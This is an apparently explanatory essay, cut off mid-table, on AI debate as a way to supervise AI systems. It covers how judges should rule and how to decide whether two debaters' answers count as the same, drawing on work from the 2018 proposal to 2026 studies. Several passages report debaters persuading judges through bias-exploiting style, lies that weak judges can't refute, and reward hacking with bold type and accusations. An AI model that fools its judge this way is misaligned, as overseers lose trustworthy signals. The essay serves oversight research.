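# Judging AI debate: when two answers count as the same, and whether a human or a model should decide

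## How AI debate works and where answers must be compared

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge who may know much less than they do. The judge's decision, called the verdict, determines each debater's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models could not yet hold such an argument. Researchers have since trained language models to debate, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

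AI debate is meant to address a limit of human feedback. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they can't do it themselves, by rating the results. Rating stops working once a result may contain a flaw that the rater can't see. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but that system may also be mistaken or lying, so something has to answer its objection, that answer may need a reply, and so on. To deal with this, Irving and colleagues proposed a contest in which two systems object to each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

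### The game of 2018

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

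After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, because the debate is meant to shape the answers during training.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead at first. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice can't win by switching her answer to Hawaii, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debater can also win by successfully arguing that nobody can answer the question with confidence.

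The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as the paper's example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Whether this produces honest debaters depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds, training will reach a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone) in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

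Complexity theory gives a reason to think that a weak judge could be enough. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the question q. If a single system offers an argument x for H to check, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true. Problems of this kind form the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, a yes requires an x that survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of alternating statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The judge still reads only one line of argument from an exponentially large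 tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real networks do not play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

The debaters learn by self-play, in which one neural network plays both sides and the outcomes are used to adjust its weights. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accordingly describes the two debaters as two instances of one agent. Self-play provides an opponent that improves at the same pace as the learner. It also keeps the two sides equally strong, which is important because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that the weaker one cannot refute. But the network also chooses both answers, and the five steps don't prevent it from choosing the same one twice.

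### Two jobs for a judge

Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer and consider this an advantage of the game, because nobody then has to reward a system for defending a falsehood. The judge can still name a winner, since the sample instruction is to pick whoever said the most useful true thing, not whoever gave the right answer. Identical answers are a problem in other descriptions of the game. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the human approves one of the two answers, and the system that gave it gets the reward. If both systems gave that answer, the approval doesn't determine a winner.

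Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, for example when they agree, but decided that the debaters should be opponents. The designers have no prior definition of honesty to reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could settle on lies that are consistent with each other.

A designer who wants the debaters to defend different answers therefore has to add a same-answer test, in which a person, a program or a model decides whether the two answers count as the same. This is separate from giving the verdict, even if one person does both. The test takes place before the debate and uses only the two answers, while the verdict comes afterwards and draws on everything the debaters said.

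The separation matters most for automation. To save human time, Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They reason that judging a debate is easier than debating, so the predictor can be weaker than the debaters and needs less data, and that anyone can measure its accuracy by showing the same debates to the predictor and to a person. That reasoning doesn't carry over to the same-answer test. The two answers are compared before the debaters have argued about them, so no opponent has had the chance to show that two similar sentences conflict, or that two very different ones mean the same thing.

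The 2018 paper does not propose a way to automate this comparison, and the problem does not arise in its theorem or its experiment. The theorem deals with yes-or-no questions, where one debater argues for yes and the other for no. The experiment uses pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Only the debaters see the whole picture. Each names a digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is an image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debater whose digit it scores higher wins.

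The results suggest that debate helped the classifier reach the right verdict. From six random pixels, the classifier alone identified 59.4% of the digits, and with debate the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Requiring the liar to name a digit at the outset helped a great deal. Without that requirement, the honest side's win rate dropped to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A search program, rather than trained networks, chose the pixels. The experimenters had fixed in advance which side was honest, and the liar tried each of the nine wrong digits in turn, so the two answers always differed. The experiment therefore didn't need a way to decide whether two answers were the same, though for digits that check would take only a single line of code.

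### What should the judge decide?

The instruction to reward the most useful true thing leaves much to the judge's discretion. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 15 July 2020, Abram Demski looked for a more exact rule and didn't find one that worked. Demski wanted a rule that makes truth-telling the equilibrium and also gives useful rewards long before the debaters reach it, while both are still bad at the game. A real person also had to be able to follow the rule, whether the system being judged was poor or excellent.

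His test case is adding up a list. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers, and the debaters are supposed to learn to sum lists of any length. In principle, debate handles this well. Take eight numbers that add up to 91. One debater gives that answer and says the first four add up to 50 and the last four to 41. The other debater has claimed 92, so it must dispute one of the halves, and it says the last four add up to 42. The first debater then splits those four into a pair that adds up to 19 and a pair that adds up to 22. The opponent disputes the second pair, which is 10 and 12, and the judge can add those and see that the sum is 22. A list of a thousand numbers needs only about ten splits. Irving and colleagues had described the same halving procedure for counting prime numbers.

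Now suppose the judge rules for whichever side seems more likely to be right, which Demski calls judging honestly. By the end of the debate, this judge has checked only one small sum. The 50 and the 19 are still unchecked claims, and they support the total only if the judge has some reason to trust them. A judge who distrusts the debaters can't conclude much about the total, even when the honest side has played perfectly. If one debater answers first, a judge who trusts the debaters to play well will believe that answer from the start, because a good player would have taken the right one, and will treat the other side's objections as probable lies. The first debater then gains nothing by justifying its answer.

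Early in training, the signal is poor for another reason. If one debater catches the other in a false sum, that shows the opponent is unreliable, but not that the first debater's own total is correct. An honest judge who cares only about which total is right has little reason to reward the catch, even though the debaters need to learn to catch false sums.

Demski tried stricter rules and found them no better. If the first debater to utter a falsehood loses, the safest policy is to state a total and say nothing more, since every further number is another chance to be wrong. If every unrefuted statement stands, as in school debating, whoever speaks last has the advantage. These problems don't prove that honest judging fails, and Demski left open that a moderately trusting judge might do well, but he said he would want to see the argument for it.

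Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the honest judge in an answer on 18 July, suggesting that the system could learn from more than wins and losses, for instance by training on human debates first. That is a reasonable reply about the beginning of training, but it doesn't address Demski's objection about the trusting judge at the end. The early problem also remains, since in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that choosing between two wrong answers in a way that pushes the model in the right direction was still somewhat underexplored, though he expected it to be doable.

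Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, answered Demski on 16 July with a rule that ties the judge's trust to the length of the debate. If there is no time for argument, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If there are N+1 steps and neither side challenges anything, the judge decides on the assumption that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of N steps. If the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they hold a shorter debate about it, and the verdict depends on that debate alone. Christiano took this last provision from the rules OpenAI used in its debate experiments up to the end of 2019, and cited the description in Barnes and Christiano (2020), *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*.

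The rule changes which strategy wins in the list-of-numbers example. If a debater says 92 and then falls silent, its opponent's 50 and 41 stand unless somebody challenges them, and the judge can add them to get 91. Christiano said explicitly that a debater who justifies its claim beats one who neither justifies nor challenges. If the silent debater does challenge, the argument moves down to the next split, and a debate over a false sum eventually reaches a pair of numbers that the judge can check.

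The drawback, which Christiano granted, is that the judge now follows a convention that is false for much of training. Early on, the debaters can't defend their statements, and even at the end the judge knows only that neither side expected to gain much from a challenge. Christiano called the question of what a judge may infer when two conflicting answers both look defensible "basically the open research question", though he did not think a lack of precision about it was what held debate back at the time. Demski was partly satisfied after reading the OpenAI rules. For sums, where every claim breaks into smaller claims of the same kind, Christiano's rule seems to answer the objection once the debaters have learned to challenge. It is much less clear what the judge should assume about a question that doesn't break up so neatly.

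### The remark about "the same answer"

Part of Demski's objection concerns the answers themselves, and no rule about challenges removes it. If the debaters answer in turn, the first can take the best answer and leave the second with a worse one, so a judge who knows the order can make a good guess at who is right before anyone argues. Irving and colleagues had foreseen that moving first might help or hurt a debater. Their remedies included simultaneous statements and running each debate twice with the order reversed.

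Rohin Shah, who had commented on early versions of the 2018 paper, likewise urged a symmetrical game in the comments under Christiano's answer. Demski replied that this replaces one problem with another. When one network plays both sides and answers simultaneously, it will tend to give the same answer twice. Requiring the two answers to differ doesn't help, because it pushes both away from the best one.

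Shah's solution was to discard cases where the two answers match, then either draw new answers or move on to another question. This requires deciding whether the answers match, which Shah addressed in one sentence: "'Same answer' can be evaluated by a human, or by an automated model."

This is plainly true for digits, totals and most place names, but Demski doubted that it holds in general. It can be unclear whether two answers are different, and also whether they exclude each other. For example, "Bali" and "Indonesia" are different replies to the holiday question, but a traveller can act on both. Two answers may also rest on different ontologies, meaning different sets of objects, properties and relations for describing the world. One answer might treat irrigation as a matter of engineering and the other as a matter of economics. Demski raised this last point mainly as a difficulty in ranking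 the arguments, so it affects the verdict as well as the same-answer test.

He also suspected that part of the trouble was artificial. If the two sides defended entirely unrelated claims, the judge would only have to rank the arguments, without deciding whether the claims were different or incompatible. The question also doesn't arise when sides are assigned, which is how Kosoy had always pictured debate, with one system arguing for yes and another for no. Shah accepted Demski's list of difficulties with one reservation. He thought two answers to the same question are meaningfully easier to compare than answers to different questions, though the comparison may still be hard. Neither of them proposed a criterion for the human or the model to use in deciding whether two answers are the same.

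## What the comparison does to training

A debate can teach a network which of two answers is better only if the answers differ. Demski objected both to having the debaters answer in turn and to having them answer simultaneously. Most of the fixes he and Shah discussed need a test for whether two answers are the same, so mistakes in that test affect what the network learns.

### Answering in turn

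In one of the physics puzzles in *Writeup*, an ice cube with a pocket of air trapped inside floats in a glass of water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same once the cube has melted. It stays the same, because the floating cube already displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs next to nothing. A competent debater who answers first will say so. If the rules require the second debater to give a different answer, it can only choose "rises" or "falls", which are both wrong.

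Knowing the order prejudices the judge more as the first debater improves. Suppose the first answer is right in 95% of debates. A judge who knows the order then starts with odds of 19 to 1 in the first debater's favor. An honest judge should rule for the second debater only on evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear if the second debater is right as if the first is. Few arguments are that strong, so the verdict would hardly depend on them, and the debaters would learn little about arguing.

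This suspicion of the second debater is at least reasonable, but judges can also favour a speaking position for no good reason. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than chance in all but one of the pairings.

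Fixing the answers before the argument starts seems to make the order of moves matter less. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment with six pixels, the honest side won 87.4% of the time when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figures were 67.4% and 81.5%.

Designers can also correct for a judge's bias directly. Irving and colleagues suggested borrowing komi from Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. But if the second answer really is worse, the bonus would reward worse answers. Holding a second debate with the roles reversed doesn't help either, because the best answer still comes first, only from the other debater.

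Demski considered letting the debaters answer in turn but hiding the order from the judge. However, the debaters can still discuss the order. The first can point out that its rival's answer looks chosen to be close to the right answer without matching it, and a sensible judge would treat that as evidence. If the debaters can inspect each other's internal activations, the first may be able to prove it. Irving and colleagues had proposed this access because it would make deliberate lies easy to discover, so hiding the order might mean giving up a safeguard.

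Kosoy suggested a way to keep the secret by using four systems. Two answer the question and then drop out. A coin toss that only those two can see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The other two systems debate the answers without access to the coin or to the answerers' activations. The judge then gives each answer a probability of being right. The proponent's reward is the probability given to its own answer, and the opponent's reward is the negative of that number.

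An opponent who repeats the proponent's answer doesn't lower the probability assigned to that answer, so it has a reason to offer a believable rival. Nobody has to decide whether the answers match. But the opponent benefits from any answer that makes the judge less confident in the proponent's, even a false one. Irving and colleagues had wanted a game in which no debater is rewarded for fooling the judge.

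### Answering at once

If both debaters answer at the same time, neither goes first. Recent experiments often have debaters write their arguments this way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), both debaters write simultaneously, and the experimenters swap the order in which the arguments appear. But the experimenters also assign one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. When two copies of a network choose their own answers, answering at the same time makes them likely to agree.

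How likely depends on how spread out the network's answers are. Take two invented cases. Early in training, the network answers the ice question with "stays the same" 70% of the time, "rises" 20% and "falls" 10%. If it answers twice independently, the chance that the two answers have the same meaning is

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

Later the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the chance that two answers match is 96.06%. The other 3.94% of pairs differ, so it takes about 25 pairs on average to find one worth debating. If the most likely answer reaches 0.998 and the other two share the rest equally, it takes about 250 pairs.

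This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right. If a network gives one answer 98% of the time, two copies of it agree equally often whether that answer is "rises" or "stays the same". Shah had suggested that if almost all the answers match, training is probably finished. Demski replied that agreement isn't a great sign of good answers, since two copies of one network can agree early in training too. This seems to me the strongest objection in the exchange.

 

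Agreement between two copies of one network is weaker evidence for an answer than agreement between two experts who studied the question separately, because the copies share their weights and therefore their mistakes.

Adding random noise to the network may not help for long. Demski expected that training could remove the noise's influence fairly early, because the noise carries no useful information about the question.

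Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, proposed letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer and calling the result a draw. He granted that this doesn't give a very good training signal, but thought it might have better equilibria, since neither debater has to abandon the right answer. Kosoy likewise saw no harm in a tie that scores 0 when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Kosoy argued that a learning algorithm will keep searching for answers that score higher than zero.

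That works only if the network sometimes tries a better answer and wins with it. Demski gave three reasons why it might not: the right answer may be too rare, most alternatives to the usual answer may be much worse, and the network may not yet be able to defend the right answer. Suppose the network usually answers "rises" and occasionally gives the right answer, "stays the same", which wins only 40% of debates against "rises". The right answer then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so training makes it rarer.

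If the debaters answer in turn and may repeat each other, a draw can also result from the order in which they answer. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes language models giving verdicts on moral dilemmas one after another. Claude and GPT agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only 40% of the time when GPT did. These models weren't competing for a reward, so trained debaters might behave differently, but under a draw rule the same two models would have drawn much more often in one order than in the other.

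Demski previously thought that ties should go to the first debater. This gives the second debater a reason to disagree, but if the first has already given the best answer, the second's best option is a plausible lie. The judge then has the same reason as before to distrust the second debater's answer.

### Discarding the matches

Shah's proposal to discard matching pairs has two versions. The first moves on to a new question, which takes little computation, but the network then learns nothing from the questions on which its answers match, including those it consistently gets wrong. The second draws new answers to the same question, which keeps those questions in training but requires the 25 or 250 draws in the examples above. Demski preferred the second version, though he worried about the amount of resampling.

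In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematical problems after reading two of their own earlier attempts. The debate is cooperative and uses an answer key instead of a judge. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the training procedure drops any problem on which all eight get the same reward. This removes both the problems the model always solves and those it never solves.

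An answer key at least lets the experimenters tell questions that the network always gets right from questions that it always gets wrong in the same way. In a judged debate without a key, the two look identical. In the invented late case, all eight answers would agree about 85% of the time.

For the remaining problems, Liu and colleagues tried pairing solutions at random and pairing the most common answer with the second most common. They shuffled the order within the second kind of pair because the most common answer is more likely to be right, and the model might otherwise learn to pick whichever answer came first. Demski had the same worry about a judge who knows which debater answered first.

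### Making the answers differ

Shah also suggested importance sampling, a standard method for learning about one probability distribution from samples of another. Suppose the first debater answers as usual, and the second draws only from the network's answers that differ in meaning from the first. Every pair now differs, but rare answers turn up too often. To correct for this, the designer weights each debate by the pair's probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the altered procedure.

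If the first answer's meaning has probability P, excluding it multiplies the chance of every other answer by 1/(1 − P), so the correct weight is 1 − P. In the late example, a debate that starts from the 98% answer gets a weight of 0.02, and one that starts from a rare answer gets 0.99. The average weight is 0.0394, which equals the share of pairs that would differ without the exclusion. Importance sampling avoids wasting draws on matching pairs, but with these weights the average training update from each question stays just as small.

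Shah noted that the method requires P, the original probability of each answer. With a language model, it is easy to compute the probability of a string (an exact sequence of words and punctuation) by multiplying the probabilities of the string's parts. But P is the probability of a meaning, which can be phrased in many ways.

In another invented case, the network can produce 20 strings that mean "stays the same", each with probability 0.04, and one that means "rises", with probability 0.2. The most likely string means "rises", although "stays the same" is four times as likely as a meaning. If the first debater says "stays the same", P is 0.8 and the debate should get a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Using the probability of the string instead gives 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, almost five times the correct weight.

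Comparing strings also overstates how often the debaters disagree. The strings differ in 92.8% of pairs, but the meanings differ in only 32%. Out of 1,000 pairs, a string comparison would send 928 to debate, and in 608 of those both answers would mean "stays the same".

To estimate P, the designer can draw many answers and group them by meaning. Grouping them requires the same-answer test again, with up to 28 comparisons for eight answers. Importance sampling therefore wastes fewer draws but relies more on the test.

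Shah's other idea was to give the network an extra reward for varied answers, called an entropy bonus, and gradually remove it during training. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. In the example with 20 phrasings, the entropy of the meanings is 0.72 bits and that of the strings is 4.18. The difference comes entirely from rewording, so a bonus calculated on strings would reward the network for paraphrasing. A bonus calculated on meanings needs the same grouping as before. It also rewards variety regardless of quality, so the designer has to remove it eventually.

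### When the test is wrong

All of this assumes that the same-answer test makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it misses 5% of real matches and wrongly matches 10% of the pairs whose answers differ. The designer discards every pair the test marks as the same and holds a debate on the rest.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three meanings | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
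| Pairs with the same meaning | 54% | 96.06% |
| Pairs that reach debate through a missed match | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Pairs that reach debate and really differ | 41.4% | 3.5% |
| Share of debates between identical answers | 6% | 58% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but as the network converges, more pairs match and fewer are real disputes. Matches that the test misses therefore make up a larger share of debates. With these error rates, debates between identical answers become the majority once about 95% of pairs match. To keep them below 10% of debates in the late case, the test could miss only about 0.4% of matches.

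The same errors make it harder to tell when training has converged. With a perfect test, the number of draws needed for each debate grows without limit as the answers converge, and Shah proposed this growth as the sign to look for. If the test misses 5% of matches, the number levels off at about 20. In the late case, it is about 12 instead of the 25 that a perfect test would give, so the network's answers appear to differ more often than they do.

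When the comparison misses a match, two debaters argue for the same answer, and one wins while the other loses. The two rewards roughly cancel out for the answer itself, but training reinforces whatever else distinguished the winner, and much of that may be style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge one debate each about a detective story. In most of the debates, a language model had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example with jargon, extra length or fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, averaged over debates where that side was right and debates where it was wrong.

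Models can pick up such habits in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answers and another criticises the answer. When the experimenters weakened the judge and allowed a rebuttal, the answering model began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against its critic.

When two matching answers are mistaken for different ones, the judge's instructions can make the problem worse. The rules in *Writeup* tell the judge that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims. If both have given the same answer, that instruction leads the judge to look for a difference in honesty that may not exist. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, which rewards the most useful true statement, the debate could still teach the network to explain a shared answer better, but not to choose a better answer.

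A false match is harder to notice, because no debate takes place. False matches are more likely between answers that are close together, and then the same dispute is skipped every time, so drawing more pairs doesn't make up for them as it would if they were random. If the ice cube is floating in salt water, for example, the level rises very slightly as it melts, because fresh meltwater is less dense than the salt water the cube displaced. If the test treated "rises very slightly" as equivalent to "stays the same", those two answers would never be debated against each other, and the network would get no reward for moving from the wrong one to the right one.

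False matches can also encourage vague answers. If the reward is zero for a match and −1 for a lost debate, a debater with a weak answer does better by wording it so loosely that the test counts it as the same as its rival's answer.

A designer could respond to the growing harm from missed matches by loosening the test as training goes on, so that it calls more pairs of answers the same. In the late example, suppose this cuts missed matches to 0.5% but raises false matches to 40%. Identical answers then make up 17% of debates instead of 58%, but two out of every five real disputes are never debated. Late in training, those are likely to include the fine distinctions that the network still has to learn.

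## What counts as the same answer

The error rates in the last section assumed that two answers either are the same or are not, and that a test can get this right or wrong. But that depends on the standard, and there are at least five to choose from:

1. **Same string.** The two answers consist of the same characters.
2. **Same value.** Fixed rules turn both answers into the same standard form, as with 1/2 and 0.5.
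3. **Mutual entailment.** Neither answer could be true while the other is false.
4. **Same relative to the question.** The answers may differ in meaning, but not in anything the question asks about.
5. **Same for the asker's purpose.** The asker would do the same thing after hearing either answer.

The list runs only roughly from strict to loose, because even identical strings can mean different things. If both debaters answer "20 degrees" but one means Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, a string comparison counts their answers as the same.

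### Strings, values and entailment

More often, comparing strings is too strict. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. In one, the question is whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, and the reference answer is "Napoleon's", so "Napoleon" doesn't match.

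Researchers often give partial credit for shared words. The usual score, token F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. The score still measures wording. If a passage says Southern California has "infrequent rain", the answer "rain" is wrong but scores 2 × 1/3 = 0.67. The answers "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" describe the same rise in sea level but score 0.

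A rule for converting units would match the two sea levels. Such rules work well where answers have an agreed notation. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that programs can often recognise equal mathematical expressions, even though each can be written in infinitely many ways. But a rule also determines which differences to ignore. In *CorpusQA*, a benchmark of questions about large document collections, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tell models to give dates as a year and a month. Under that rule, 3 March and 28 March of the same year are the same answer. That may be fine for a question about annual reports, but not for one about whether a passport will arrive before a flight.

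Comparing results instead of notation carries a similar risk. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, count two database queries as the same if they return the same results. One of their examples is a request for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. If every horror film in the database cost 20 million, the two queries return the same list, although they could return different lists from another database.

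Mutual entailment compares meanings, so it matches "the level stays the same" with "melting doesn't change the level". It works less well on short answers, because an answer like "Bali" is neither true nor false until someone combines it with the question. It also counts two answers as different when one gives more detail. "It stays the same, because the floating cube already displaces its own weight" entails "it stays the same", but the reverse doesn't hold.

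A more serious problem is that entailment can be as hard to check as the question under debate. Suppose the question is which number opens a lock. One debater answers "the millionth prime" and the other "15,485,863". These are the same number, so one answer can't be true while the other is false. But a judge who can't count primes wouldn't know that, and counting primes is one of the tasks Irving and colleagues wanted debate for. The judge would need a debate about whether the answers are the same before deciding whether to hold one about the lock.

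### A question as a partition

Semantics, the study of meaning, offers a looser comparison. According to van Rooy's *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin argued in 1958 that knowing what a question means is knowing what counts as an appropriate answer to it. Groenendijk and Stokhof's *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984) treats a question as a partition of all the ways the world might be. The partition divides these possibilities into non-empty cells, with each possibility in exactly one cell. Two possibilities belong to the same cell if the complete true answer to the question is the same in both.

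A yes-or-no question has two cells. "Who is coming to dinner?" has four if Paul and Nina are the only possible guests: nobody, only Paul, only Nina, or both. With n possible guests, it has 2ⁿ cells.

For the ice cube, suppose there are four possibilities: the water level falls by 1 mm, doesn't change, rises by 1 mm or rises by 2 mm. The question "Does the level rise, fall or stay the same?" sorts them into three cells:

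{−1}, {0}, {+1, +2}.

"It rises by 1 mm" and "it rises by 2 mm" can't both be true, but both fall in the last cell, so relative to this question they are the same answer. If the question were "By how much does the level change?", each possible change would have its own cell and the two answers would be different.

Bulian and colleagues also found that whether two answers are the same can depend on the question. One SQuAD question asks what types of teachers are retiring the most. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are the same answer to that question, though on their own the first describes an institution and the second describes people.

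Whether two answers count as the same also depends on what the asker already knows. "Nina broke the window" and "the person who had the key broke the window" can each be true without the other, but they give the same answer to someone who knows that Nina had the key. Groenendijk and Stokhof call such answers pragmatically equivalent, and in one of their examples the asker's belief about who fits the description is false. A debate judge who wrongly believes that Paul had the key will treat "Paul" and "the person who had the key" as the same answer, so a real disagreement will not be debated.

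Many replies don't pick out a single cell. Groenendijk and Stokhof call a reply a partial answer if it rules out some of the complete answers that the asker still considers possible. Two partial answers can plausibly count as the same if they leave the same cells open, though this test doesn't help with replies like "it depends". For example, a debater asked whether the water level changes might say "not if the water is fresh". That rules out neither yes nor no, but it is useful because the asker now knows to find out whether the water is fresh. Groenendijk and Stokhof recognised such indirect answers, but their account relies on a notion they defined only informally.

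Some questions don't fit a partition well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply "Ann isn't coming" disposes of the question without answering it as the asker intended. A partition can't represent the difference between that reply and a yes-or-no answer.

### What the asker will do with the answer

Van Rooy's question "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" is also awkward. On the partition account, the complete answer lists every shop that sells one, but a tourist needs only one shop. If two debaters name different shops, their answers differ by every standard discussed so far, yet either would be enough for the tourist. In a 1973 version of his theory, Hamblin let a question have several true answers, so the answers can overlap and no longer form a partition.

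Van Rooy explains when one shop is enough by looking at the decision the asker faces. He describes the decision by the probability of each situation, the available actions and the payoff of each action in each situation. His aim is to measure how useful an answer is, but the same description gives a standard of sameness: two answers match if they make the same action best. In his example, the situations u, v and w are equally likely, and the payoffs are these:

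| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 7 | 4 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

If the asker learns that the situation is v, action 2 is best. If the asker learns only that it is v or w, action 2 is still best, with an average payoff of 5.5 against 1 for action 1 and 2.5 for action 3. The two answers are therefore interchangeable for this asker, though the first is more informative. If the payoff of action 3 in situation w were 12 instead of 4, action 3 would be best after hearing "v or w", with an average payoff of 6.5. The two answers would then no longer be interchangeable, even though the question and the answers themselves are unchanged.

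Counting answers as the same when they serve the user's purpose equally well is risky in training. The designer often doesn't know what later users will do with an answer, and the standard may treat a true answer and a false one as the same. For example, someone who only wants to know whether a half-full glass of salt water will overflow can act equally well on the false answer that the water level stays the same and the true answer that it rises very slightly.

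The purpose of asking can also require a finer distinction than the question does. If the glass is 1.5 mm from overflowing, a 1 mm rise and a 2 mm rise call for different actions, though both count as the answer "rises".

### One direction or two

Bulian and colleagues compare a system's answer with a reference answer, and they deliberately make the comparison one-directional. On their definition, an answer a₂ is good in place of a₁ if it meets two conditions, taking the question and its context into account:

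- a₂ contains at least the relevant information in a₁ and omits none of it.
- a₂ adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

For example, one question asks why Warsaw has so many plant species, and the reference answer is just "location". A system's answer, "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", adds relevant detail, so it should get full credit. If the long answer were the reference, "location" would fail because it omits that detail.

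This asymmetry is reasonable when a₁ is known to be right, because the comparison is meant to decide whether a₂ is also acceptable, and an answer that improves on the reference should pass. In a debate, neither answer has been accepted in advance. Whoever runs the test has to choose one debater's answer as the reference, and the result can depend on that choice. For example, the two answers about Warsaw match if the short one is a₁, but not if the long one is. The order of the answers would then matter again, even if the debaters had answered simultaneously.

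Running the comparison in both directions solves this, but the designer still has to decide whether a match requires both directions to succeed or only one. If it requires both, the Warsaw pair goes to debate, and the debaters can argue about whether the extra detail is right. If one is enough, the pair is a match, and the network isn't rewarded for the fuller answer. Requiring both seems better when the extra detail might be false.

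The condition about misleading information causes more trouble. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters, who could consult a Wikipedia passage, accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". In a debate, the claim about medication might be what the debaters dispute, and the person or model comparing the answers would have to settle it before hearing the arguments.

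### Different answers can both be right

Even a perfect same-answer test shows only whether two answers differ, not whether they can both be right or whether either is wrong.

If the question is what happens to the water level when an ice cube floating in fresh water melts, "rises" and "falls" are mutually exclusive, and both are wrong. "Paul is coming" and "Nina is coming" are compatible, but one of them may still be false. Different answers can also both be right, as when the task is to give a graph that has a cycle, an example Chandak and colleagues mention. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its starting point without using any line twice. A triangle and a square each have a cycle, so both are correct answers.

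Suppose a question asks for a graph with a cycle, and the reference answer is a triangle. A square is also correct, but a judge who compares it with the triangle would mark it wrong. Comparison can also take more work than checking the answer directly. To tell whether two graphs are the same, the judge has to find out whether relabelling the points of one would produce the other, which is harder than following a square's four sides to see that it has a cycle. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the task.

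If one debater answers with the triangle and the other with the square, the test correctly classifies the answers as different and the pair goes to debate. Because the game is zero-sum, one debater is then punished for a correct answer. A partition prevents this for questions that fit it. Its cells don't overlap, so at most one of two complete answers in different cells can be right, though both can be wrong.

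### Six hard cases

In each pair below, the two answers don't match as strings or under ordinary rules for numbers, units and dates. At most one answer entails the other, so whether they count as the same depends on the question or on the asker's purpose.

| Question and answers | Entailment | Relative to the question | For the asker's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Louvre? "Paris" / "France" | From Paris to France only | Different if the asker wants the city, the same if the asker wants the country | Same for choosing a phrasebook, different for booking a train |
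| Will it rain tomorrow? "Yes" / "Probably" | Neither way | Different, since "probably" leaves "no" open | Same for packing an umbrella, perhaps different for moving a wedding indoors |
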